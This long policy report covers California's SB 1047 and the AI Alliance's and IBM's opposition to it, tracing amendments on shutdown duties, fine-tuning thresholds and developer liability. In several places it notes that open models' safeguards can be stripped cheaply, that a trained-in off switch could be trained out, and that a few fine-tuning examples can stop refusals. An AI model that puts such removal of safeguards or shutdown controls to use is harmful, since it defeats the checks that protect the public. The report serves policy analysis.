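# IBM and the AI Alliance's opposition to California's SB 1047

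## The bill, the AI Alliance and IBM's part in the opposition

California's Senate Bill 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, would have required companies that train the largest AI models to test them, guard against their use in catastrophes such as attacks with biological weapons, and be able to shut them down. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, wrote the bill. The legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Its opponents included many technology trade associations, several large AI developers and the AI Alliance, a group that IBM and Meta launched to promote open development of AI.

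The Alliance published a statement against the bill in May 2024 and a later one in favour of a veto. IBM helped found the Alliance, but the two have separate records on the bill, and IBM's is much thinner.

### What the bill required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to "covered models", whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million in computing at average cloud prices. Fine-tuning a covered model, which means training it further on new data, created a new covered model if it took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The bill used the term "covered model derivatives" for unmodified copies, copies combined with other software, and copies fine-tuned below that threshold.

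Only a person or company that did the initial training, or fine-tuning on that large scale, counted as a "developer", so a startup that built a product on somebody else's model did not.

Very few companies could meet this definition. In its analysis for a hearing on 18 June 2024, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) estimated that the threshold was roughly ten times the computing power used for any existing model. By that estimate, the bill covered no model at the time and would apply only to companies that later spent more than $100 million on computing for a single model. The committee noted that the European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 operations, a tenth as high.

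Together, the two conditions imply a price of one dollar per 10^18 operations. If computing became cheaper than that, a model trained with just over 10^26 operations would cost less than $100 million, and the bill would not cover it. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the number of operations by regulation, but only the legislature could have changed the dollar figure, apart from inflation adjustments. The committee acknowledged that lawmakers might one day need to change it.

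The duties aimed to prevent "critical harms". The main ones were mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The definition also covered harm on the same scale from a model that acted with little human oversight in a way that would be a crime if a person did it, and other harms of comparable severity. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

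Before training began, a developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse and be able to carry out a "full shutdown". In the final text, this meant stopping the training, the model and any derivatives that the developer controlled; earlier versions drew that boundary differently. The developer also had to write a safety and security protocol explaining how it would test for critical harms, how the tests accounted for later modification of the model, and under what conditions it would shut the model down. Senior staff were responsible for compliance. The developer had to publish a redacted copy of the protocol, and the state's attorney general could request the full one. The final text required developers to take "reasonable care", the standard used in negligence law, instead of the "reasonable assurance" required in earlier versions.

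According to the law-firm blog Inside Global Tech, before releasing a model a developer also had to assess whether it was reasonably capable of causing critical harm, keep the tests and results for as long as the model remained available plus five years, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. This was the bill's strongest provision because it could stop a product, while the rest of the bill governed how a company did its work.

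After release, the developer had to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026, send the attorney general statements of compliance, and report safety incidents such as the theft of a model's weights (the numerical parameters that training produces). The June version required those reports within 72 hours. It also allowed civil penalties of up to 10 percent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. The bill protected employees who reported violations from retaliation.

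The bill also required operators of very large computing clusters, those capable of at least 10^20 operations per second, to identify any customer who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. At its theoretical peak, a cluster of that size would reach 10^26 operations in about twelve days. The bill created a Board of Frontier Models and called for plans for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research.

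### From introduction to veto

Wiener introduced the bill on 7 February 2024. Three advocacy organisations sponsored it: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. The Senate Judiciary Committee took it up on 2 April, and the full Senate passed it on 21 May by 32 votes to 1.

Most of the rewriting came afterwards. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists amendments dated 5 June, 20 June, 3 July, 19 August and 22 August. The June changes removed the "limited duty exemption", which exempted a developer from most of the bill if it determined before training that its model would have no hazardous capabilities. The California Chamber of Commerce had called this a catch-22, because a developer cannot test a model that does not yet exist. The Assembly committee also found the exemption confusing and proposed abolishing it. Its removal resolved the timing objection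 but meant that every developer of a covered model would have to do the risk assessments. The June amendments also narrowed the shutdown duty and made outside audits compulsory from 2028.

In August the legislature changed the bill again, mostly in the industry's favor. The digests in CalMatters' *SB 1047* show that lawmakers dropped a planned regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and the requirement that developers certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. They also narrowed the ban on release from models that posed an unreasonable risk that they "can cause or enable" a critical harm to those that posed an unreasonable risk that they "will cause or materially enable" one. But they also made the date for the first audits two years earlier, moving it to 2026.

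The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August. The official log of actions, reproduced on the tracking site FastDemocracy, records the vote as 48 to 16, while CalMatters (2024) reported 48 to 15 the next day. On 29 August the Senate accepted the Assembly's amendments by 30 votes to 9, a much narrower margin than the 32 to 1 vote in May, even though the bill had since become milder. The bill reached the governor on 9 September, and the Office of the Governor issued its *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) on 29 September.

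### The AI Alliance and its two statements

IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance in December 2023 with more than 50 founding members and collaborators. They included chip and hardware makers (AMD, Intel, Dell), software companies (Oracle, ServiceNow and IBM's subsidiary Red Hat), AI companies such as Hugging Face and Stability AI, and many universities and research bodies, including Berkeley, Yale, Imperial College London, CERN and NASA. The alliance describes itself as a collaboration of startups, enterprises and research institutions interested in advancing AI technology, its availability and its safety. It has remained active, and in September 2026 it completed the first milestone of Project Tapestry, an effort to build a shared foundation for open AI.

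Most of these members have an interest in open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and change. (The parties to this dispute usually say "open source".) Meta publishes such models itself. Hardware makers gain when more organisations run models on their own machines. Hugging Face distributes other people's models, and university researchers can study and adapt published models that they could not afford to train. IBM also has a research stake. In later comments to a California working group, the AI Alliance's *Feedback on the Draft Report by Joint California Policy Working Group* cited Prithvi, a family of models for studying the Earth that IBM built with NASA. The Alliance therefore spoke as an interested party, though this does not make its objections wrong.

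The AI Alliance published the first of its two statements on the bill in May 2024. *Our members are building the future of AI*, the Alliance's catalogue of its core projects, lists it as "A statement in opposition to California SB 1047" and describes it as a set of perspectives and recommendations. The Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, a trade group's collection of criticism of the bill, quotes the statement's opening, which objected to "technically infeasible requirements". A coalition of trade associations used similar language in a letter to the Senate on 8 May, calling the bill's requirements "vague and impractical, if not technically infeasible". The Software and Information Industry Association published the letter (SIIA, 2024).

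The May statement came before all the amendments of June, July and August, so objections that were fair in May may not apply to the text that reached the governor.

The second statement has no date. In it the AI Alliance called for a veto, so it must come from before 29 September 2024 and most likely from after the legislature's final votes in late August. It is very short, under 200 words, and signed by the Alliance as a body without the names of individual members. Taken together, the objections on record in the two statements are these:

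- The bill contained requirements that were technically infeasible (May).
- It placed undue burdens on open-source development, which would chill innovation (raised in May, according to the later statement, and repeated there).
- It would limit startups' access to advanced models.
- It would increase reliance on proprietary systems.
- It risked holding back AI progress more broadly, and with it California's competitiveness.

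The middle three are steps in one argument. A developer that publishes its weights loses control of the copies. If the law gives the developer duties concerning those copies, the developer may decide not to publish. Startups that would have built on the published model must then rent access to a closed one. Whether the argument works depends on what the bill required of a developer once others had copies. The Alliance did not address this in its second statement, where it cited no provision of the bill. It wrote only that its concerns from May "remain", and did not mention that the text had changed.

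The Alliance was more specific a year later about a different bill, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. In a letter to legislative leaders in Albany, the AI Alliance (2025) warned of the consequences for open-source AI. In its summary of the letter, it objected to liability for "downstream uses they cannot control" and to using counts of computing operations to trigger regulation. It probably had similar objections to SB 1047.

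### IBM's own record

IBM does not appear to have published a position on SB 1047 in its own name, whether in a letter to lawmakers, an executive's statement or a lobbying filing. By contrast, The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) reported that Meta, Microsoft and Google had all sent lawmakers lengthy letters. OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener on 21 August to oppose the bill. Alliance members could comment separately, as Meta did and as Hugging Face did with the nonprofits EleutherAI and Mozilla (2024).

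IBM is also missing from the list of registered opponents in the Assembly committee's analysis of 18 June. This is weak evidence about IBM's position, because the list consists mainly of trade associations and contains no AI developers. It also omits the Alliance, which had come out against the bill the month before.

BSA, a software trade group that listed IBM as a member in 2025, registered as "oppose unless amended". This is softer than outright opposition and implies that BSA could have dropped its objection if the legislature had made certain changes. SIIA, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce all registered plain opposition. A trade group's stance is a compromise among its members, so it doesn't reveal what any one of them wanted.

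IBM's earlier statements on AI regulation in general are the best guide to its thinking. In May 2023 Christina Montgomery, then IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, urged a US Senate subcommittee to adopt what she called "precision regulation", with rules for particular uses of AI rather than for the technology itself. That September IBM made three recommendations to US lawmakers: regulate the risks of AI rather than its algorithms, hold both the creators and the deployers of AI accountable, and support open innovation instead of a licensing regime.

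SB 1047 fits some of these principles better than others. A law triggered by a model's size, whatever its use, is hard to reconcile with the first. The second is more compatible with the bill, because IBM wanted the creators of AI systems to bear some of the responsibility, not to be immune. On the third, the Assembly committee insisted that the bill created no licensing regime, though a company worried about open models could still have disliked the bill's pre-release duties.

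IBM's direct exposure to the bill was probably small. If the committee was right that no existing model came near the threshold, none of IBM's did. The company had more to lose as a user of other developers' open models, especially Meta's, if those developers stopped publishing them. That would be a good reason for IBM to share the Alliance's concerns, but it is an inference from IBM's interests, not a position IBM took.

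## The shutdown duty and access to open models

The AI Alliance said in its May statement that it expected "technically infeasible requirements" to "lower access to the field's cutting edge", but it did not name those requirements in the part that the Chamber of Progress reproduced. It was most likely referring to the full shutdown duty, because no amount of money or engineering would have allowed a developer of open-weight models to meet that duty as it then stood.

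### Why nobody can recall published weights

A model's weights are a file of numbers. Once a developer publishes the file, anyone can copy it, run it on a machine with no internet connection and pass it on. The developer has no link to those copies and usually doesn't know how many exist. A company that offers its model only as an online service can turn it off, because the model runs on servers the company controls.

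Building an off switch into the weights would not help much. Weights do nothing until other software runs them, and whoever has the file chooses that software. A developer could train the model to stop working on some signal, but users could train that behaviour out. According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024), committed people can remove the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. Those safeguards are against harmful requests, but a trained-in off switch would probably be just as fragile. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, said in Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?* that open-source developers cannot track what others change, so they cannot ensure that an "off switch" works.

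A law that required developers to be able to stop every copy of a model would in effect ban open release, because a developer could comply only by never publishing the weights. Whether SB 1047 did this depended on its definition of "full shutdown", which the legislature rewrote three times.

### How the definition changed

| Version | What the developer had to be able to stop | Did this include published copies? |
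|---|---|---|
| April and May | All copies and derivatives on computers held by "a person" | Yes, on a literal reading |
| 5 June | Copies on computers held by the original developer or a cluster operator, except under standard licences | Mostly not |
| 20 June | "A covered model", and derivatives that the developer controlled | Unclear |
| August (final) | The model and its derivatives, where the developer controlled them | No |

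The bill's shutdown wording was at its broadest when the Alliance published its first statement. The text of 8 April defined a full shutdown as stopping the model and all its copies on every computer in the "custody, control, or possession of a person". The bill defined "person" to include any individual or company, so the duty could extend to every private computer with a copy on it. The drafters may have meant only the developer's own computers, but a company deciding whether to publish an expensive model could not count on a court agreeing. This wording is hard to reconcile with Brookings's claim that the early versions clearly required developer control.

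The spring text included what became the limited duty exemption, which lifted the shutdown duty if the developer determined, before training or through tests afterwards, that its model qualified. The bill therefore prohibited the open release only of large models that did not qualify. But the standard was strict, because the developer had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to one, even after others modified it. For an open-weight model, that meant anticipating what any expert could make it do with further training. The Alliance may have had this requirement in mind too.

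Other critics made that argument explicitly. Brookings describes a letter in which Caltech researchers called the required degree of confidence "virtually impossible", and replies that the bill by then required only "reasonable assurance", defined as less than full or practical certainty. That reply rebuts the Caltech letter but not the Alliance's May statement, because the legislature added the definition, and relaxed the test for the exemption, on 5 June.

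The California Legislature also narrowed the shutdown clause on 5 June. The new text covered only computers held by the original developer or the operator of a computing cluster. It excluded models obtained under a licence that was neither discretionary nor separately negotiated. Developers of open-weight models normally offer everyone the same terms, so this exclusion removed most of the problem, including for a startup running a downloaded model on rented machines.

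The California Chamber of Commerce called the exclusions "unnecessarily difficult to interpret" and insufficient. Its criticism of the drafting was fair, since a reader had to untangle a double negative to learn whether an ordinary public licence qualified. The Chamber's coalition acknowledged that the amendments took "important steps" towards addressing the open-source community's concerns, but it still used the words "technically infeasible" from the May letter that SIIA published.

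The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection then proposed a simpler definition, which entered the bill on 20 June. Under it, a developer had to be able to stop three things: the training of a covered model, "a covered model", and "all covered model derivatives controlled by a developer". The committee explained that developers could build the shutdown capability into the hardware that trains or runs a model instead of into the model itself. It wrote that open-source developers could "rest easy" because the models they download "will not contain an immutable kill switch".

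The committee's intention was clear, but its wording was ambiguous. The phrase "controlled by a developer" applied only to derivatives, not to "a covered model". Since the bill counted an unmodified copy as a derivative, a downloaded copy should have fallen outside the duty. But one could also read "a covered model" as including the published model wherever it ran. Brookings, which is otherwise hard on the bill's critics, accepts that the wording could have caused confusion.

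In August the California Legislature closed the gap by adding "controlled by a developer" to the wording on covered models as well. The final text also required developers to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. In 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed that Wiener's next AI bill, SB 53, only require developers to disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control.

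The infeasibility objection to the shutdown clause was therefore sound in May and arguable over the summer, but it had no basis in the bill that reached the governor. The Alliance's second statement did not repeat the phrase "technically infeasible". Lemley thought compliance would still significantly burden open-source developers after the amendments. That burden came mainly from the developer's responsibility for copies that others modify, which is a separate issue from shutdown.

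### The fear of losing a model

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist and one of the bill's most prominent academic critics, was unconvinced by the committee's assurance. In *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm*, Li (2024) argued on 6 August that a "kill switch" would devastate the open-source community. She wrote that people who build on a model will hesitate to write code and collaborate if they fear that someone will delete the programs they depend on.

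Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who supported the bill, answered in an open letter that the requirement did not apply to open models outside the original developer's control. This was probably the correct reading of the June amendments, though the legislature had not yet fixed the ambiguity when Li wrote.

A startup with its own copy of the weights would keep it even if the developer shut the model down. A startup that used the developer's online service could lose access in a shutdown, but the owner of such a service can withdraw a model at any time, even without a law.

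Two other provisions came closer to what Li feared. The June version allowed the attorney general to seek a court order to delete a covered model and its weights in cases of harm or imminent danger. Such an order would have bound the party that broke the law, not everyone with a copy. The final text mentioned only injunctions in general. The bill also required operators of large computing clusters to be able to cut off the machines customers used to train or run models. This applied only to customers who used enough computing power to train a covered model, which few startups could afford.

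Li's argument is more persuasive if fear of a shutdown is itself harmful, since founders might avoid tools they believed the state could switch off, even if they were mistaken. The Markup reported that more than 130 startup founders had joined the accelerator Y Combinator in a letter warning that "vague language" in the bill could "kill California tech". Wiener put some of the blame for such fears on the bill's opponents. In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), he objected to what Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz were telling founders and the public.

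### Do open models improve security?

The Alliance also wrote in May that the bill would "thwart advancements in safety and security". R Street Institute's *Coalition letter on California bill SB 1047* argues that open models have played an essential part in safety research and in interpretability, the study of how models work internally. Much of this work requires the weights, which owners of closed models rarely share with outsiders. The Assembly committee accepted part of the argument. It wrote that independent experts cannot examine the inner workings of closed tools, but that people can easily alter open ones, for instance to make deepfake pornography or targeted propaganda.

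This argument does apply to models above the bill's threshold, because if dangerous capabilities appear first in the largest models, outside researchers have the most to learn from them. But developers can't recall a model they have published, and that also matters more for the largest models. When someone finds a flaw in ordinary open-source software, its maintainers can issue a fix and most users will install it. If someone finds that a published model can help make a biological weapon, the developer can release a safer version, but people who want the dangerous one can keep it. This hardly matters for most models, but when a model might cause a critical harm, it is a strong reason to test before publication, as the bill required.

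Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor long associated with open culture on the internet, argued that SB 1047 would make open models safer and more widely used. In *Big Tech Is Very Afraid of a Very Modest AI Safety Bill*, Lessig (2024) also accused powerful technology interests of trying to kill the bill despite claiming to support AI safety. His argument about open models is plausible if businesses avoid them because nobody has vouched for them. But it assumes that developers would keep publishing their largest models after taking on the cost of the tests and the legal risk, which the Alliance doubted.

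### Would startups and academics lose access?

Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from California, shared the Alliance's worry about access. In a letter to Wiener published by the House Science Committee Democrats, she predicted that developers would stop releasing open models if the law held them liable for misuse by others. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* describes the fear that Meta would do the same, leaving nothing for startups that could not afford to train a model from scratch.

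Startups could have kept every open model they already had, along with any future model that cost less than $100 million to train, so "nothing" is an exaggeration. They risked losing access to the most expensive future models. In its coalition letter, the R Street Institute acknowledged that the bill would not ban any existing open model, but predicted "a gradual legislated phasing out of open-source AI near today's frontier".

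The risk was larger in May, because the bill did not gain its $100 million condition until 5 June. Until then, it covered every model trained with more than 10^26 operations, as well as any model whose training made it likely to match the performance of such a model by 2024 standards. As computing became cheaper, that definition would have covered smaller and smaller developers. The Alliance's warning about access, like its infeasibility claim, was therefore stronger when first made than when the Alliance called for a veto.

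The Alliance offered little evidence about models above the threshold. Its second statement gives no examples. Its later comments to the California working group cite Prithvi, which is useful open research, but specialised models like it need far less computing power than the threshold. Prithvi therefore does not show what startups would lose if developers stopped publishing models that cost over $100 million.

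Dean Ball, a policy analyst, made a more relevant argument about the future. When Wiener introduced the bill, Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional's *California's Effort to Strangle AI* that it would "effectively outlaw all new open source AI models". After a round of amendments, he narrowed the claim in Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is amended*, writing that the liability provisions would make open AI "challenging, if not impossible" at the future frontier. This version is harder to dismiss because Ball conceded that today's models would be safe from the bill and objected only to its effect on the models it was meant to cover.

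Critics also worried that researchers would themselves become subject to the bill:

- Yacine Jernite, a researcher at Hugging Face, told Fortune (2024) that public or philanthropic organisations might also train covered models.
- Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Mozilla warned in their letter that startups, researchers and academic institutions would probably soon pass the bill's threshold.
- Li accepted that academic models were below the threshold, but argued that a shift of investment towards public research would bring them under the bill.

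The cost condition answers most of this concern, since a university would have to spend more than $100 million on computing for a single model to be covered. The bill also defined a "developer" as a "person", which the final text limited to individuals, companies and other nongovernmental bodies. That seems to exclude government laboratories and perhaps state universities, though private universities and charities would not have been excluded.

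Wiener insisted that he did not want to end open release. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* reports that he told a sceptical audience at Y Combinator, "I support open source." He pointed to the amendments he had made after talking to open-source developers, many of whom had raised the shutdown clause. His answer to Lofgren, *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), described innovation and public safety as complementary goals. These replies dealt well with the shutdown clause, but they could not settle whether Meta or anyone else would still publish a covered model, because that depended on how much legal risk a company would accept for something it gave away.

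### CalCompute

The bill also offered startups and academics a public computing cluster, CalCompute. In a statement in the June committee analysis, Wiener promised that it would let startups, researchers and community groups take part in developing large AI systems. At that stage, the bill required the state's Department of Technology to hire consultants to create the cluster.

The final text provided for much less. It called for a consortium of 14 members, drawn from universities, labour organisations and other groups, to design a framework for CalCompute and estimate its cost. The consortium would have reported to the legislature by 1 January 2026 and tried to place the cluster within the University of California. Even this work depended on the legislature funding it in a budget act. R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* described the final text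 fairly when it complained that CalCompute had become "a mere feasibility study" and might never exist.

Even a finished cluster would have only partly answered the Alliance's objection. Academics and startups could have used it to run and adapt open models, or to train modest ones of their own. But it would not have given them the weights of a frontier model that its developer chose to keep closed, and training a comparable model would have taken more than $100 million worth of computing. Wiener revived the plan in SB 53, which his office says creates CalCompute to provide AI infrastructure for startups and researchers.

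## Developer liability for models that others modify

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can train the model further until it stops refusing dangerous requests, and then use it in an attack. Opponents of SB 1047 objected that the original developer would be liable for that attack, even though someone else had altered the model and committed the crime.

The AI Alliance itself said little about developers' liability for models that others modify. In its second statement, it complained of "undue burdens" on open-source development but did not mention liability. It explicitly objected to liability a year later, in its letter on New York's bill.

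The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies made the argument in more detail. In April, CalChamber (2024) warned that developers could be liable if they failed to anticipate and prevent every harmful use of their models by others. In August, CalChamber (2024) added that developers could be liable even if a third party had jailbroken the model (bypassed its safeguards). In a letter that the technology trade association CCIA (2024) published later that month, a coalition argued that the risk would prevent developers from open-sourcing large models. Meta raised the same legal risk in its own letter to Wiener.

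The most specific version of this objection came from Brooks (2024), the head of public policy at Stability AI, a founding member of the Alliance. He wrote in *California's AI Reforms Scare All Developers, Not Just Big Tech* that developers would have to guarantee a model's safety even after "ten million dollars of modification by sophisticated bad actors".

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) quotes CalChamber, which wanted liability to rest with "the user who intended to do harm". Using a biological weapon is already a crime, so the bill would not have excused that user. The dispute was over whether the developer should also have a duty to make such an attack harder.

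### When responsibility passed to the fine-tuner

Under the April and May versions of SB 1047, modifying a model never ended the original developer's responsibility for it. The 8 April text defined a "derivative model" as any copy of a model, modified or not, and excluded only models trained entirely independently. Unless its model qualified for an exemption, the original developer needed reasonable safeguards to stop people from causing a critical harm with a derivative and from creating such a derivative. These duties applied even if another company spent more on fine-tuning than the developer had spent on the original training.

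On 5 June the California Legislature amended the bill so that a fine-tuned model no longer counted as a derivative if the fine-tuning took more than 25 percent of the computing power used for the original. Because the threshold was a percentage, developers of the largest models were responsible for the largest modifications. Fine-tuners also needed to know how much computing power the original had taken, so the bill required developers to share enough information for them to work out whether they had exceeded the threshold.

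The Assembly committee replaced the percentage with a fixed number, 3 × 10^25 operations, which entered the bill on 20 June. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model using that much computing power created a new covered model and became its developer. The committee wrote that responsibility then "switches over to the party that fine-tuned the model". The original developer's testing still had to address the possibility that somebody would use its model to create another covered model.

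In August the legislature added a second condition: the fine-tuning also had to cost more than $10 million. This protected smaller companies from becoming "developers" by accident as computing became cheaper. But it also meant that the original developer could remain responsible for larger modifications. If computing cost less than about 33 cents per 10^18 operations, somebody could fine-tune a model with more than 3 × 10^25 operations for less than $10 million, and so not take over responsibility for it.

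### One model and two fine-tuners

Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations for $150 million and publishes the weights. One company fine-tunes it with 4 × 10^25 operations, which costs about $30 million at the same price per operation. Somebody else fine-tunes it with 10^22 operations, for about $7,500. The table shows who would have been responsible for each fine-tuned model, and the maximum civil penalty for a first violation and for a later one.

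| Version | Fine-tuned for $30 million | Fine-tuned for $7,500 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 June | Original developer: $15 million, then $45 million | Original developer: $15 million, then $45 million |
| 20 June | Fine-tuner: $3 million, then $9 million | Original developer: $15 million, then $45 million |
| August (final) | Fine-tuner: $3 million, then $9 million | Original developer, on the likely intended reading: $15 million, then $45 million |

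The larger job used 20 percent as much computing power as the original training, which was below the 5 June limit of 25 percent but above the fixed limit that replaced it. The smaller job was far below every limit.

The penalties are 10 and 30 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the covered model. Before 5 June, they were based on the whole cost of developing the model, excluding labour, and the committee's June summary still described them that way. The fine-tuner's penalties of $3 million and $9 million are based only on its own $30 million. If a court also counted the original training, they would rise to $18 million and $54 million.

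The final text also contains what looks like a drafting error. The California Legislature meant to define a derivative as a copy whose fine-tuning fell short of the threshold for a new covered model. But the clause covers fine-tuning that used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations and cost *more* than $10 million. Read literally, it made the $7,500 version neither a covered model nor a derivative, so the duties on derivatives would not have applied to it. A developer could not have relied on this reading, because a court might well have followed the clause's evident purpose, and the developer's tests had to assess the risks of later modification anyway.

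Brooks put the amount of modification that a developer had to withstand at $10 million. At the prices in this example, it was actually $22.5 million, the cost of 3 × 10^25 operations, because a new covered model had to meet both conditions.

### The committee's doubt

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection supported the bill but questioned its fine-tuning threshold. Because that threshold was 3 × 10^25 operations and models were covered from 10^26, the developer of a model just large enough to be covered would have to guarantee its safety even after others fine-tuned it with nearly a third of the compute used to train it. The committee wrote that "it is not clear that this is possible."

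The committee compared the amount of data used to train a model with the amount needed to begin changing its behaviour. According to leaked specifications, which the committee warned might not be entirely reliable, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that a language model processes. OpenAI said that its models' behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, which the committee put at roughly 200,000 tokens, or about one part in 65 million of the reported training data. The $7,500 job in the example above used one part in 20,000 of the original computing power, so it would have been more than enough to change how the model behaved.

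A hundred examples may be enough to stop a model from refusing requests, but they won't give it a new ability, such as expertise in virology. The committee's figures therefore matter most for a model that already has dangerous knowledge but refuses to share it. Anyone who publishes such a model has to assume that users will remove the refusals, and has to judge the model by what it can do without them. A developer can test that before release by removing the refusals itself, but it is much harder to predict what a group could add by spending $10 million on further training with specialised data.

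The committee left the problem unresolved and left the state agency to revise the number from 2027, once there was more evidence about how much fine-tuning makes a safe model unsafe. A developer deciding in 2025 whether to publish a model would have had to use the original number.

### From reasonable assurance to reasonable care

A developer's liability for modified models depended on how well it had to protect against modification. The June text required "reasonable assurance" that neither the model nor its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final text required the developer to take "reasonable care" to avoid producing a model or derivative that posed such a risk.

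Under the assurance standard, which concerns the result, a developer that had run every sensible test might still fall short if the tests left too much doubt. The care standard concerns the developer's conduct, so a court would ask whether the developer had acted as a reasonable company would in its position.

The final text listed four considerations for a court to weigh, none of them conclusive:

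- the quality of the developer's safety and security protocol
- how faithfully the developer followed it
- how the protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models
- how rigorously the developer investigated and managed the risks

The third could have caused trouble for open-weight developers. Many companies with similarly powerful models would keep their weights private, which lets them watch for misuse and withdraw a model if something goes wrong. A court might have made allowances for a developer that could do neither, but the bill did not instruct courts to do so.

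Even so, the change of standard undermines the broadest version of the objection. CalChamber's *Artificial Intelligence* retrospectively describes the bill as an attempt to make developers "guarantee that their models would never result in certain harms", and Brooks also used the word "guarantee". Neither the June text nor the final text required a guarantee, since even reasonable assurance meant less than certainty.

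The final text also limited the harms that counted to those caused or materially enabled by the developer's creation, storage, use or release of the model. When somebody combined the model with other software, the resulting harm counted only if the model had materially contributed to that software's ability to cause it.

### Enforcement and the August amendments

Only the attorney general could sue a developer for failing to meet the bill's safety duties, but the bill left victims' rights under other laws intact.

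The 5 June text barred civil penalties for violations before 2026, but a court could have imposed one for later violations even if they harmed nobody. The final text kept the 2026 date and allowed a penalty only if the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. A developer that had merely neglected its protocol would probably have faced a court order to comply. Ordinary injury or an imminent threat would have been enough for a fine, so the final text was stricter than *Guide to SB 1047* suggested. In that guide, the AI commentator Zvi wrote that a developer could be fined only if its violation caused or materially enabled a critical harm.

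Besides penalties, the attorney general could seek monetary and punitive damages, and the bill set no cap on either. After a cyberattack that caused $500 million of damage, a damages claim could have been many times the $15 million penalty in the example.

The May coalition letter that SIIA published also warned of "potential criminal liability", because the bill required a senior officer to certify compliance under penalty of perjury. Wiener called public warnings about this misleading, since perjury requires purposeful conduct. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) replied on 2 August that the legal test was willfulness, and that officers would have to swear to matters of judgement, such as the size of a risk. An honest mistake would still not have been perjury, but the firm reasonably argued that lawyers would tell their clients to list every conceivable risk, which would make the certificates less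 informative. The August amendments replaced the certificate with a signed statement of compliance and dropped the reference to perjury.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, influenced several of the August changes. In a July letter to Wiener, it offered to support the bill if he amended it to drop the planned Frontier Model Division, limit enforcement before any harm had occurred, and treat the quality of a developer's protocol as evidence of reasonable care. The final text made most of these changes. It also dropped a rule requiring developers to publish uniform prices, as Anthropic had asked, but kept the customer checks for computing clusters that the company had wanted removed. In August, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. Crowell & Moring's *Gov. Newsom Vetoes AI Bill but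 Leaves the Door Open* (2024) lists the company simply as a supporter.

Anthropic does not publish its models' weights, so liability for other people's copies was not a pressing problem for it. Most of the changes it asked for helped all large developers equally. In a letter published by CCIA, the coalition acknowledged that the amendments removed the perjury provision but insisted that they left most of the bill's central problems unresolved, starting with liability for models that others build.

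### Did negligence law already apply?

Wiener replied mainly that developers already faced liability. In his letter of 1 July to Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz, he argued that the bill created no new liability for startups because it exempted models that cost less than $100 million to train and existing law already applied. Andreessen Horowitz disputed both points.

The firm's case on the first point was mostly weak. It wrote that "anyone who has access to a covered model and modifies it in any way" would be subject to the law. This confuses the models the bill covered with the people who had duties under it. A startup that made a small change to a covered model would not have become its "developer".

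The firm also wrote that at least three existing models, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Llama 3.1 405B and probably GPT-4, exceeded the threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations. But that threshold applied only to fine-tuning a model that was already covered, and the threshold for a model trained from scratch was 10^26. As evidence that startups would exceed $100 million, the firm wrote that many had raised more than that from investors, but raising that much doesn't mean spending it on computing power for one model. The firm was right that the fine-tuning threshold had no dollar condition at the time. The legislature added one later that month.

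Andreessen Horowitz's argument about new liability was stronger. California's Civil Code makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee noted in its analysis of the bill. But negligence law normally applies only after somebody has been hurt, and it doesn't require a company to write a safety protocol, hire an auditor or report incidents to the state. SB 1047 added those duties, along with penalties based on the cost of training.

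The firm also pointed out that contracts between developers and users often bar negligence claims for purely economic loss. This legal argument was less relevant, because the victims of a biological attack would have suffered more than economic loss and would have had no contract with the developer.

The bill's effect on contracts mattered more for open models. Publishers of open software usually include a licence term that disclaims liability for whatever users do with it. The final text voided any contract term that waived liability for a violation of the bill, or shifted it to someone else, in exchange for access to the model. A developer therefore could not have published its weights on the condition that each user accept the legal risk.

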